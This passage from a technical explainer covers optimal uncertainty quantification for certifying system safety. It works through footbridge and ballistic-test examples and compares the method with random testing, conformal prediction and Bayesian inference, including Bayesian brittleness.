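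Another case in the closed form appears to be wrong, though it does not affect the midpoint. For a result of 0.4 at x = 0, the printed formula gives a failure probability of 1/6. The response could rise from 0.4 at x = 0 to 0.7 at x = 0.3, then fall to 0 at x = 1. A system that spent 5/7 of its time at x = 0.3 and 2/7 at x = 1 would have an average response of 0.5 and a failure probability of 2/7, which is higher than the formula's value.

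### Why a better result can give a worse bound

| Result at the midpoint | Highest possible response | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/6 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 4/9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |

The bound on the probability of failure gets worse as the result at the midpoint improves from 0.1 to 0.5. A better result there means that the response may also be higher elsewhere, and a system with higher best responses can fail more often and still reach its average. With a result of 0.1, the response never exceeds 0.6, so the system must succeed at least five-sixths of the time to average 0.5.

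This is consistent with the rule that new information cannot raise the upper bound. The bound was 1/2 before the test, and a result of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, while no result raises it.

The bound then drops from 1/2 to 0 as soon as the result exceeds 0.5. At 0.5, the system can fail only at the end of the range, but nothing limits how often that one input occurs, so it may account for half of all operation. At 0.501, no input can cause a failure. The bound depends on whether a failing input exists, however small the region of such inputs.

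With a tolerance of 0.45, a result of 0.4 would make the system safe, 0.5 would make it indeterminate, and 0.6 would make it safe again. The verdict cannot be "unsafe" in this example, because the system might always run at an input where the response is good, so the lower bound is 0.

A small measurement error matters a lot near the jump. If the instrument is accurate to 0.01, a reading of 0.505 is consistent with a true value of 0.5, so the bound is still 1/2. Sullivan and colleagues handle such errors by letting the true value lie anywhere within the instrument's error of the reading, which adds scenarios to the information set.

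### Thirty-two shots at aluminium plates

The main physical example uses 32 shots from the gun at the California Institute of Technology, this time with steel balls fired at aluminium plates. The declared range covers plates 1.57 to 3.18 mm thick, angles from 0 to 30 degrees, and speeds from 2,300 to 3,200 m/s. The response is the area of the hole, and failure means that this area is no larger than some threshold.

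They assumed that the hole area changes by at most 6.9 mm² per millimetre of thickness, 0.075 mm² per degree and 0.1 mm² per metre per second. They also assumed that the three inputs are independent and that the average hole in operation is at least 11 mm². The average in the 32 tests was only 10.2 mm², so this last assumption did not come from the test results.

As in the one-input example, the bound depends on how good the best response could be. The largest hole that fits the information is 39.9 mm², in the thinnest plate, hit square-on at about 3,139 m/s. No shot tested anything like this combination, so the figure comes from carrying over a result from a thick plate:

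| Step | Hole area (mm²) |
|---|---|
| Measured: thickest plate, 30 degrees, 3,235 m/s | 16.0 |
| Change to the thinnest plate | + 11.0 |
| Change to a square-on hit | + 2.3 |
| Change to 3,139 m/s | + 9.6 |
| Allowance for scatter between identical shots | + 1.0 |
| Largest possible hole | 39.9 |

For a similar shot at 3,036 m/s, if a hole of 2 mm² or less counts as failure, the worst case is a mix of 39.9 mm² and 2 mm² holes that averages 11 mm². The upper bound on the failure probability is therefore (39.9 − 11)/(39.9 − 2), or 76%.

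This is a very weak guarantee, given that the smallest hole in the tests was 6.3 mm². If the 32 shots had been drawn at random from operating conditions, the failure probability would be below 9% with 95% confidence. But the experimenters fired only at 0 and 30 degrees, and their choice of shots had no connection to how the system would be used.

For thresholds of 2 mm² and above, the bound depends only on those two shots, not on the other 30. One of the two was slightly faster than the declared range allows. At thresholds of 1 mm² and below, other shots also affect the bound. For example, two square-on shots through thin plates, at 2,485 and 2,614 m/s, guarantee a hole of at least 1.3 mm² in such plates at every speed between them.

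If more tests were possible, Sullivan and colleagues would next test the combination that might give the 39.9 mm² hole. They expect the bound to fall considerably if the hole is much smaller, but their own assumptions suggest a more modest drop. Even if that test gave a hole of 12 mm², a hole of 32.8 mm² would still be possible at about 2,941 m/s, and the failure probability could be 71%.

### Finding the results that matter

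Sullivan and colleagues propose an algorithm for large data sets in which only a few results affect the bound. It starts with no test results and works in rounds:

1. Work out what the bound would be after adding each remaining candidate result, and use this to choose which to add.
2. Find the worst scenario that fits all the results added so far.
3. Check which of the unused results contradict that scenario. These are the candidates for the next round.
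4. Stop when none do.

The final bound is correct for the whole data set because the worst scenario fits every result, including those the algorithm never added. The printed version of the algorithm adds the result that leaves the bound highest. The aim is to finish in about as many rounds as there are relevant results, so adding the result that lowers the bound most would seem to fit better, though the stopping rule gives the right answer either way.

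Sullivan and colleagues compare this to the simplex algorithm in linear programming, which can take exponentially many steps in theory but usually needs far fewer. They left a detailed numerical analysis of their algorithm to later work. In the aluminium example, using only the two relevant shots did not noticeably shorten the calculation. The number of inputs affects calculation time much more. With K inputs, the search has 3K + 2ᴷ unknowns, which is 17 for three inputs and more than a million for 20.

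During the search, the worst scenario settled on a single thickness and a single angle, and only the speed still varied. Restricting the search to such scenarios was a much better shortcut and made the search much faster, but it can miss the true maximum.

### Distance and the number of inputs

The further an input is from the nearest test, the less we can infer about it from that test. In the one-input example, a result of 0.6 at the midpoint rules out failure, because no input is more than 0.5 away. The same result at x = 0 leaves an upper bound of 3/8, because inputs can be up to 1 away.

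With several inputs, the possible changes add up, as they did for the aluminium plate. Sullivan and colleagues define the gap of a data set as the most that the response at any input in the range could differ from the response at the nearest test. If every test clears the failure threshold by more than the gap, the system cannot fail anywhere in the declared range, however often each input occurs.

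The table shows the gap for tests on an evenly spaced grid when each input runs from 0 to 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Inputs | Tests with 11 values per input | Gap | Tests needed for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.05 | 11 |
| 3 | 1,331 | 0.15 | 29,791 |
| 10 | 26 billion | 0.50 | About 10²⁰ |

The gap also limits how accurately the oscillation of each input, which is required for McDiarmid's inequality, can be estimated from old data. The best estimate from the data and the Lipschitz constants can be too high by up to four times the gap.

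A good physical model can reduce this problem. If the analyst knows that the model is within some fixed distance of the true response everywhere in the declared range, the guarantee does not weaken far from the tests. *Optimal uncertainty quantification with model uncertainty and legacy data* (2014) describes a version of this for nylon projectiles hitting aluminium plates at 5 to 7 km/s. The method uses old tests to establish, to a stated confidence, the probability that the real response lies within a certain distance of the model. It then computes the bounds using the model in place of the real system. However, the model's error in the old tests has to be a fair guide to its error in operation.

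### Error bounds for neural networks

Much the same reasoning applies to a neural network trained on examples to predict a response. In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh bound the network's error at each input, so they don't need an input distribution or an average over inputs. But their bounds do not give a failure probability.

Suppose the true response and the network's prediction each change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and they agree at a training example. At an input 0.3 away, the true response could be 0.3 higher and the prediction 0.3 lower, so the error is at most 0.6. In general, the error is at most twice the Lipschitz constant (here 1) times the distance to the nearest training example, plus an allowance for noise.

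Ataei and colleagues sought tighter bounds by designing a two-part network. The first part passes each input through its own small network, whose steepness they cap during training. The second part combines the results using splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points taken from the training data. The error of the first part is a sum of distances, one for each input, so it tends to grow with the number of inputs.

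Unlike the simple bound, this sum doesn't account for new combinations of familiar values, because it compares each input separately with the nearest value in any of the selected training examples. Suppose the footbridge examples include heavy crowds on cold days and light crowds on hot days. A heavy crowd on a hot day would then add nothing to this part of the error bound, although no example contains that combination. The second part of the bound may or may not make up for this.

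To test the bounds on missing data, Ataei and colleagues added a bump 10 units high to the middle of each of five simple functions and removed all the training examples from that region. Their bounds contained the true value everywhere in the gap for all five functions. Two other neural-network methods missed the true value at 54% to 98% of the inputs there. However, the average error bound in the gap ranged from 7 to 37 units across the functions, which is often too wide to be useful.

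A Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes the function is smooth, did nearly as well with much narrower bounds. Its bounds missed the true value for only one of the five functions, at 7.5% of the inputs in the gap, and were on average between 0.6 and 2.5 units wide. It may have done well because the hidden bump is a bell curve, the same shape this Gaussian process uses to relate nearby points.

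The guarantee also depends on the Lipschitz constant, which Ataei and colleagues estimated from the training data. In a separate test with a noisy wave, the true value fell outside the bounds 1.5% of the time with the full estimate, 6.6% with half of it and 44.5% with a tenth. An estimate that is too low may not be detectable from the training data. If the hidden bump had been a quarter as wide, one of the five functions would have been almost flat across the training examples on either side of it, so the estimated constant would have been close to zero and the bounds would have missed the bump completely. An analyst therefore needs some other reason to trust the constant, such as a physical law.

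### Variables nobody declared

Every scenario in an information set describes the response as a function of the declared inputs over their declared range. If the range ends at 600 people, every scenario assigns zero probability to a crowd of 700, so the bounds do not apply on a day when 700 people cross.

A deeper problem arises when the response function has inputs the analyst does not know about, which Owhadi and colleagues call "unknown unknowns". If marching in step affects the sag, the same number of people in the same weather can produce two different sags. No function of crowd size, wind and temperature can describe that, so the true scenario is outside the information set and the guarantee fails. Once someone thinks of marching, the analyst can declare it as an input, but then needs test results or assumptions about its effect.

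The aluminium tests show signs of such a variable. Two shots with the same recorded thickness, angle and speed made holes of 11.07 and 11.32 mm², so something unrecorded must have differed. Sullivan and colleagues added the 1 mm² allowance because of this scatter. It covers hidden causes of any kind, as long as their combined effect stays within that amount.

But scatter reflects only the variables that changed during the tests. If all the plates came from one batch, the results do not show how a more brittle batch would behave, and more shots at plates from that batch would not help. The analyst could choose a larger allowance to be cautious, but the old data cannot show how large it needs to be.

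## Where do the assumptions come from, and what if they are wrong?

Every verdict from optimal uncertainty quantification, including "safe", assumes that the true scenario is in the information set. The calculation does not test this assumption. Owhadi and colleagues draw the set from known physical laws, expert opinion and experimental data, and any of these can be wrong.

### Laws, experiments and experts

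Physical laws usually fail because someone applies them outside the range where they hold. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of Newtonian physics at speeds close to that of light. A more everyday example is the rule that a steel beam sags in proportion to its load. The rule is accurate for ordinary loads, but once the steel starts to yield, each extra person adds more sag than the last. An analyst who used the rule to limit how much sag each extra person can add to the footbridge would exclude the behaviour that leads to failure.

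Experiments can go wrong, and analysts can misinterpret their results. For example, a gauge may be badly calibrated, or an analyst may take "the average sag was 6 mm in June" to mean "the average sag is 6 mm".

Assumptions based on expert judgement are often the hardest to check, because people tend to ask experts when they have no data. One example is the independence of the inputs, which most applications of the method assume. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses the same assumption for a system with a backup. If each fails at most once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in 100 million. But Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm independence and no strong reason to believe in it, since some situations are hard for both. Without independence, the optimal bound is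 one in 10,000, because the two might fail on exactly the same demands. With a tolerance of one in a million, the verdict is therefore safe if independence is assumed and indeterminate if it is not.

### One false average

The footbridge with an average sag of 6 mm has an upper bound of 0.10 on its failure probability, so it counts as safe at a tolerance of 0.15. Suppose the gauge is miscalibrated and records only half the true sag.

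| | What the analyst believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Average sag | 6 mm | 12 mm |
| As a fraction of the maximum | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Upper bound on the failure probability | 0.05/0.5 = 0.10 | 0.1/0.5 = 0.20 |
| Verdict | Safe | Indeterminate |

The bridge may still be safe, but it may also sag by 60 mm on one day in five, twice as often as the certified bound allows. The analyst's arithmetic is correct, and a more thorough search for the worst scenario wouldn't help, because every scenario with an average of 12 mm is outside the set.

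A gauge that doubled every reading could cause the opposite error. If it showed an average of 72 mm, the analyst would call the bridge unsafe. But the true average would be 36 mm, and a bridge that sags by exactly 36 mm every day never fails.

### How wrong can an assumption be?

Owhadi and colleagues recommend examining how sensitive the bounds are to each assumption and investigating any that strongly affect them. For the footbridge, the analyst can calculate how wrong each assumption would have to be to change the verdict if the others were correct.

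| Assumption | Stated value | The bridge is no longer certifiably safe if |
|---|---|---|
| Average sag | 6 mm | it is above 9 mm |
| Sag at which the bearings work loose | 60 mm | it is below 40 mm |
| Smallest possible sag | 0 mm | the deck can rise by more than about 3.5 mm |
| Largest possible sag | 120 mm | (no effect) |

The third row is easy to overlook, but a deck may arch slightly upwards in hot weather, and those days would offset dangerous days in the average. So the gauge and the upward movement would be worth checking, but not the 120 mm.

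Changing one assumption at a time can make a verdict look more robust than it is. If the average is 8 mm rather than 6 mm, the upper bound is 8/60, or 0.13. If instead the bearings work loose at 50 mm rather than 60 mm, the bound is 6/50, or 0.12. The bridge is classified as safe in either case, but if both assumptions are wrong, the bound is 8/50, or 0.16, and the verdict is indeterminate.

It is better to include this uncertainty in the information set. The analyst can state that the average is between 4 and 8 mm and that the bearings work loose somewhere between 50 and 60 mm. The search then finds the worst combination automatically. Someone still has to choose how wide these ranges are, and wider ranges make an indeterminate verdict more likely.

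Owhadi and Scovel quote a complaint that most statisticians accept the need for sensitivity analysis but rarely do it, because the computations are difficult and differ from problem to problem.

### Results that contradict the information set

An experimental result shows that an assumption is false if no scenario in the set could produce that result. Suppose the footbridge with the faulty gauge actually sags by 60 mm on one day in five and not at all on the others. If its average sag were 6 mm, it could sag by 40 mm or more on at most 6/40, or 15%, of days. An inspector checking with a tape measure would find that it does so on 20% of days, which contradicts the assumed average.

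Counting sags of 30 mm or more would not expose the error, because an average of 6 mm allows sags that large on 20% of days. Other counts made with the same gauge would not expose it either. The gauge would record 30 mm on one day in five and zero on the rest, which averages 6 mm, so the check has to come from a separate source.

Old test results can also contradict an assumption. If the deck sagged by 40 mm under 400 people and 55 mm under 500, each extra person added 0.15 mm on average, which contradicts an assumption that each adds at most 0.1 mm. No scenario fits both measurements and the assumption, so the information set is empty and there are no meaningful bounds. At least one of the three must be wrong, but the contradiction does not show which, and the analyst may be tempted to drop the least convenient one.

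Other assumptions are true at first but later become false. Bloomfield and Rushby describe using measurements called safety performance indicators to watch for this. For example, the argument that a self-driving car won't hit pedestrians might include the claim that it stays at least a metre away from them. If one car often breaks the one-metre rule, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the safety argument itself may be wrong. The footbridge's gauge could provide a similar check if the owner left it running.

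### Why random samples are hard to include

So far, we have treated the value assumed for the average sag as either right or wrong. In practice, the owner has to estimate it from a limited number of days.

Suppose the sag averages 6 mm over 200 randomly chosen days. The true average may be higher, because the sample may have missed some of the worst days. Hoeffding's inequality, a close relative of McDiarmid's, puts the true average below 16.4 mm with 95% confidence. The upper bound on the failure probability is then 16.4/60, or 0.27, and the verdict is indeterminate. To lower the limit on the average to 9 mm, the owner would need about 2,400 readings with the same average, or more than six years of daily measurements.

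The chance that the bridge fails on a given day is separate from the chance, here at most 5%, that a random sample is so unrepresentative that the stated limit on the average is false. The owner can reduce the chance of a false limit only by accepting a weaker bound on the chance of failure. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9%, for example, raises the bound from 0.27 to 0.36.

The same 200 days can also give a very different answer if the sag never reached 60 mm. The analyst can then ignore the average and use only the absence of failures. If the failure probability were above 1.5%, 200 days without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. This gives an upper bound of 0.015, also with 95% confidence, so the bridge is classified as safe.

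So it is unclear what the "optimal" bound from a sample would be, a question Owhadi and colleagues left open in 2010. The bound depends on how the analyst uses the data, and an analyst who tries several methods and keeps the most favourable result can no longer claim 95% confidence.

### Estimation as a game

Owhadi and Scovel returned to the question in *Towards Machine Wald*. They pose the Markov problem twice, first without data and then with a random sample. In the second version, the analyst has to choose a rule that turns any possible sample into an estimate.

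The definition of the best rule comes from the decision theory of the mathematician Abraham Wald, who treated statistics as a game against the universe. The analyst chooses a rule, and the universe chooses a scenario from the information set. The analyst's loss is the rule's average error over the samples that the scenario might produce. The best rule has the smallest loss in its worst scenario.

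The loss can also be the probability that the estimate misses the true value by more than some distance. The analyst then finds the smallest distance that keeps this probability at or below 5% in every scenario, which gives the narrowest 95% confidence interval whose width is fixed in advance. Without any data, the interval runs from one optimal bound to the other and the best estimate is their midpoint, so the game extends the 2010 method. For the footbridge with a 12 mm average, the result is 0.10 plus or minus 0.10.

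Wald's theory defines the best rule but usually gives no practical way to compute it. Owhadi and Scovel quote the statistician Jacob Wolfowitz, who warned that anyone trying to apply the theory to specific problems was "likely to be disappointed". They propose building computation into the theory, as in machine learning. Researchers there count a problem as solved only when they have an efficient algorithm with a guarantee. But the paper outlines a research programme and does not certify any actual system.

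### Discarding scenarios that make the data improbable

Hamze Bajgiran, Batlle and colleagues (2021) made a more practical proposal in *Uncertainty Quantification of the 4th kind*. Owhadi and Scovel, who helped develop the 2010 method, co-wrote the paper, which criticises worst-case optimisation as robust but weak in accuracy and in its use of data. The basic form of the method ignores observations altogether, although an analyst can add them through inequalities such as Hoeffding's. Bayesian methods use the data but depend on a prior, an assumption about how plausible each scenario was beforehand. Wald's approach averages the error over every sample that might have occurred, even after the analyst has seen the one that did.

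The fourth method combines parts of the other three:

1. For each possible value of the unknown parameter, calculate how probable it makes the observed data. Divide by the highest such probability. The result, between 0 and 1, is the relative likelihood.
2. Discard every value whose relative likelihood is below a threshold, α.
3. Play a game on what remains. An opponent chooses the true value, the analyst chooses an estimate, and the analyst loses the square of the distance between them.

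The best estimate is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the remaining possibilities, and the ball's radius is the largest possible error. If the unknown quantity is a single number, the ball is an interval and the estimate is its midpoint.

To set α, the analyst first chooses an acceptable chance of discarding the true value, say 5%. The actual chance depends on what the true value is, so the analyst considers the highest it could be and picks the largest α that keeps it within 5%.

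Hamze Bajgiran and colleagues illustrate the method with a biased coin that lands heads four times in five tosses. Working through their example at several thresholds gives these figures for the probability of heads:

| α | Values kept | Estimate | Largest error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1/32 | 0.24 to 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 89% |
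| 0.5 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.80 only | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |

The first row is the worst case, which ignores the tosses. The last row is the value that fits them best, with no allowance for unlucky tosses. For a 5% limit, the right threshold is 1/32. If each head stood for a failure and the tolerance were 0.15, we could call the system unsafe with 97% confidence, because every value kept is above 0.15. Without the tosses, the system would be indeterminate.

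For large samples, a standard formula gives α without a long calculation. With one unknown parameter and a 5% limit, it gives 0.147. With only five tosses, though, that threshold can discard the true value more than 18% of the time, so the formula is unsuitable for the small samples common in certification.

Unlike the 2010 framework, the method also assumes that the analyst has a model that gives the probability of the data for every value of the parameter. This is easy for coin tosses, but for a footbridge it means assuming a family of distributions for the sag. If the true distribution is not in that family, the stated confidence may be wrong. The computer must also find the remaining possibility furthest from the centre, and if it misses it, the ball will be too small.

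### Can a list of assumptions ever be complete?

Every remedy so far starts from written assumptions. An analyst can relax them, test them or attach a confidence level to them, but can't do this with an assumption nobody has noticed. Some critics conclude that no one can prove a system safe in an open world, where new kinds of things keep turning up. A proof would need a complete account of what the analyst doesn't know. A list drawn up 20 years ago of everything that might cross a footbridge would probably not have included rented electric scooters.

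Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar position from experience with aircraft and other critical systems. In their view, very high confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They also say that assumptions about a system's environment are often among the most difficult and error-prone parts of engineering it, and that even the best methods of finding hazards are imperfect. Many disasters result at least partly from unexpected interactions between components that each work as specified, and engineers had often drawn the system's boundary too narrowly. Their examples include Chernobyl and the crashes involving the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software.

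Bloomfield and Rushby point out that automated reasoning can guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the premises may be untested. Optimal bounds also follow from assumptions that may be untested.

The best defence of the method is that it makes its assumptions explicit. Owhadi and colleagues argue that other approaches often add convenient assumptions or discard information to suit a particular technique, risking "a sophisticated answer to the wrong question". When the assumptions are written down in an information set, a critic can identify a false one and the analyst can recalculate without it. The analysis improves if it can reach the same classification from fewer or weaker assumptions.

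A narrow claim also needs a shorter list of assumptions. A certificate that a bridge's bearings will not work loose under the weight of a crowd does not cover a lorry hitting a pier, but it is still useful if everyone understands its limits.

This reply is only partly convincing, because some assumptions, such as the choice of inputs and the definition of failure, are part of how the problem is framed. Listing the constraints does not make them easier to notice. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend protection that works even when the analysis is wrong, such as independent safeguards and plans for recovery. On the footbridge, a beam under the deck could catch it if the bearings worked loose, whether the cause was a crowd, a scooter rally or something nobody had thought of. The engineer would still have to assume that the beam was strong enough, but would not need to predict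 the cause of the failure.

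## How does it compare with random testing and Bayesian inference?

Optimal uncertainty quantification can classify a system from facts about it, without any random tests. Random testing doesn't require those facts but takes a great many trials. Bayesian inference combines test results with a judgement about which scenarios are more plausible, and a small change in that judgement can sometimes reverse the conclusion.

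### Counting the trials

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to run the system n times under operating conditions and count the failures. Suppose the footbridge's owner decides to certify the bridge if it fails in no more than ε/2 of the trials. The certificate is then wrong only if the measured share is at least ε/2 too low. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such an error to

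exp(−nε²/2).

Setting this to 5% gives n = 2 ln(20)/ε², or about 6/ε² trials. For aviation's tolerance of 10⁻⁹, Owhadi and colleagues estimate the number at around 10¹⁸.

This is far more than necessary if no failure occurs, because Hoeffding's inequality also has to hold for systems that fail half the time, whose measured failure rate varies a lot from one set of trials to the next. A direct calculation requires fewer trials. If the failure probability is above ε, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/ε.

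| Tolerance | Trials by Hoeffding's inequality | Trials if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60,000 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 6 million | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10¹² | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 3 billion |

Three billion flight hours is still too many to complete before an aircraft enters service. One aeroplane flying day and night would take about 340,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would take about 34 years.

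Even a safe system can easily fail at least once in 3/ε trials. If its true failure probability is half the tolerance ε, it has only a 22% chance of completing them without a failure. For a 95% chance, its failure probability must be nearly 60 times lower than the tolerance. A plan that allows one failure is easier for a safe system to pass but needs about 4.7/ε trials.

### Tests from the wrong days

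Both counts hold only if the trials are independent and come from operating conditions. Suppose 2,995 random days without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the footbridge's failure probability is at most one in 1,000. Then the second team moves in, and match days become 20 times as common. If no kind of day has become more than 20 times as common, the failure probability is now at most 20 in 1,000. But no such multiplier exists for a kind of day that never occurred during the tests, so the old trials put no limit on how often the bridge fails on those days.

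An engineer who knows where failures come from can run fewer trials. Suppose the bridge can fail only on match days, and these make up exactly one day in 100. To meet a tolerance of one in 10,000, the engineer then has to show that the bridge fails on at most 1% of match days. That takes 299 match days without a failure, compared with about 30,000 days chosen at random. This is a simple case of importance sampling, which runs more trials where failures are likely and then corrects the estimate for having done so. The reduction comes entirely from the two added facts about match days, and the certificate is invalid if either is false.

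Other methods reduce the number of trials by assuming that the response function is smooth. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods spread the trials evenly over the inputs instead of drawing them at random. According to Owhadi and colleagues, these methods need roughly (1/ε) × (ln 1/ε)ᵈ trials for d inputs. With a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 7,000 trials for one input but 250 billion for ten. Stochastic expansion methods, which approximate the response by a sum of simple functions, can need even fewer trials, but only if the engineer knows the input distribution and there aren't too many inputs.

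### What optimisation cannot replace

Random testing has one great advantage over the method because it accounts for variables nobody has declared. If crowds sometimes march in step across the bridge, a random sample of days will include such crowds about as often as they occur, even if the engineer never thought of them.

Optimisation also cannot turn weak information into a tiny bound. If only the average sag is known, the upper bound is that average divided by 60 mm. For the bound to be 10⁻⁹, the average sag would have to be 0.00000006 mm, less than the width of an atom. The method produces very small bounds only when the information rules out nearly every way of failing, as when ten independent inputs all have to go wrong at once. An engineer who has neither such information nor billions of trials cannot certify a system to 10⁻⁹ by either method.

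### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a popular technique in machine learning, puts a margin around a prediction. It gives a guarantee from a modest number of examples without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Suppose an engineer forecasts the footbridge's sag for each day and wants a margin that the forecast error will exceed on at most 5% of days.

1. Record the error on 99 days. These are the calibration scores.
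2. Assume that the next day is exchangeable with those 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 days are equally probable.
3. The next day's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
4. Use the 95th smallest recorded error as the margin. The next error exceeds it only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of at most 5%.

With K scores and a permitted miss rate δ, the margin is the score whose rank is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the forecast is poor, but a poor forecast leads to a wide margin.

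However, this guarantee is an average over all the calibration records the engineer might have collected. An unusually calm 99 days would give too narrow a margin, which wider margins from unusually stormy periods would offset in the average. Certification needs a guarantee for the record the engineer actually has. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured the difference with an image classifier that returns a set of possible labels. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 1,000 calibration images and aimed for sets that contain the right label 90% of the time. The standard method achieved 90.1% on average, but only 54.7% of the trials reached 90%.

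A stricter version of conformal prediction adds a second probability, β, for the chance that the calibration record is misleading. With β at 10%, 90.4% of draws reached the target, and the average set grew only from 1.8 labels to 2.0. But this version gives a finite margin only if (1 − δ)ᴷ ≤ β, the same condition as for trials without a failure. For a miss rate of one in 1,000 and 95% confidence, it needs 2,995 calibration scores, the same as the number of failure-free trials that random testing would need.

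### Conformal prediction when inputs shift

Exchangeability fails when the new inputs differ from the calibration inputs. Long and colleagues calibrated the image classifier on clean pictures and tested it on pictures with added noise. Coverage, which is how often the set contains the right label, fell from 87% at the mildest noise level to 50% at the strongest.

They also predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later by assuming that each kept its speed and heading. A circle calibrated on vehicles driving straight had a radius of 20.3 metres and was meant to contain 90% of the true positions, but it contained 66.9% for turning vehicles. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference. The circle's reliability depends on how much the errors change, which the engineer may not be able to guess from how different the inputs look.

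Long and colleagues restore the guarantee with ideas from distributionally robust optimization, which the next section covers. The analyst specifies how large a shift to allow for. The simpler of their two models, based on the Wasserstein distance, assumes that every score can rise by at most η, so adding η to the margin is enough. The other model also lets a share ρ of cases change by any amount, and compensates by using a higher-ranked calibration score. With η at 5 metres and ρ at 5%, the circle for turning vehicles grew to 36.7 metres and contained 96.9% of positions.

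The calibration data do not determine the right budget. For the noisy pictures, Long and colleagues chose it so that one of their methods reached its target at the mildest level of corruption, and every method did worse as the corruption increased. Like a Lipschitz constant, the budget is an assumption about untested conditions, and Long and colleagues describe estimating it from data as an open problem.

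The second model also requires ρ to be smaller than δ. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, the analyst would have to know that fewer than one case in a billion could change without limit.

### What a prior adds

The footbridge with an average sag of 12 mm is indeterminate because the analyst doesn't know how common dangerous bridges are among those with the same average. A Bayesian analyst supplies this missing information through the prior. Bayes' theorem then multiplies each scenario's prior probability by the probability of the data under that scenario, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

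Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan give an example in which this works well. A bag contains 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the others are fair. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the odd coin is

1 / (1 + 101 × 2⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.91.

Small mistakes in the analyst's assumptions have little effect here. With 100 coins, an analyst who assumes the ordinary ones are fair when they land heads 49% of the time would give the odd coin a probability of 0.91 after ten heads, instead of 0.93. The effect of a larger mistake disappears with more data. An analyst who believes there are a million coins would give the odd coin a probability of only 0.001 after ten heads, but 0.999 after thirty.

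A prior is most useful when it describes a real population, such as thousands of bearings from the same factory. It also makes test results easy to include, and the analyst doesn't have to search for a worst case. But Owhadi and colleagues object that priors for rare failures are often unavailable or partly arbitrary, and that outweighing a prior can take as many samples as random testing.

The choice of prior can greatly change how much testing the footbridge needs. Suppose the analyst wants to be 95% sure that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000, and the bridge never fails during the trials. If the prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, this takes 2,994 days, one fewer than random testing. If the analyst instead starts out 50% sure that the bridge cannot fail and spreads the other 50% evenly over that range, 18 days are enough, because almost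 all of the confidence comes from the prior.

More data cannot correct a Bayesian model that excludes the true distribution. Suppose an analyst wrongly assumes that a quantity follows a bell curve. With enough data, the posterior will settle on the right mean and standard deviation, but the estimated probability of a value six standard deviations from the mean can still be too low by a factor of up to 14 million.

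### Brittleness

The model in that example is badly wrong, but Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) found that even a model that is almost right may not be safe. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, they called this extreme sensitivity to small model errors "brittleness".

One theorem about Bayesian inference starts with any ordinary model and prior, and allows small changes to the model. The size of a change is its total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new models give to the same event. However small the permitted change, if the data are precise enough, some permitted model moves the posterior estimate to the top of the range possible under the prior, and another moves it to the bottom. This holds for any number of data points. Two analysts could therefore use nearly identical models,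 see the same data and reach opposite conclusions about whether a bridge is safe.

For example, suppose a footbridge is either good, meaning it never fails, or bad, meaning it fails on half of all days. The analyst is 99.9% sure it is good. A gauge records one sag to the nearest 0.01 mm, and both kinds of bridge have a one in 10,000 chance of producing that reading. A second analyst uses the same model, except that a good bridge is a billion times less likely to produce this reading.

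| | Good bridge | Bad bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Probability of the reading, first model | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Posterior probability, first model | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Probability of the reading, second model | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Posterior probability, second model | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |

The probabilities the two models give for any single reading, or any set of readings, never differ by more than one in 10,000. But they differ only on the reading the gauge actually showed. More readings don't necessarily help, because one nearly impossible reading is enough to rule out the good bridge. The example in the paper works the same way, with a narrow gap cut into a smooth curve where the data fall.

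Another theorem concerns priors that are only partly specified. Suppose the analyst fixes the distribution of the first k moments (the average, the average square and so on) of an unknown quantity between 0 and 1, and leaves the rest of the prior open. With precise enough data, the posterior estimate of the average can be anything from 0 to 1, however large k is.

The data may need to be extremely precise, though. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) gives a formula for a version of this example. To guarantee that some prior puts the estimate above 0.9, the data must be accurate to about one part in a million when k is 1, and to about 2.5 parts in 10¹⁵ when k is 3. No gauge on a footbridge could measure that accurately. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan acknowledge that for data of fixed precision, fixing enough moments seems to remove the problem.

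### Is the worst model too strange to matter?

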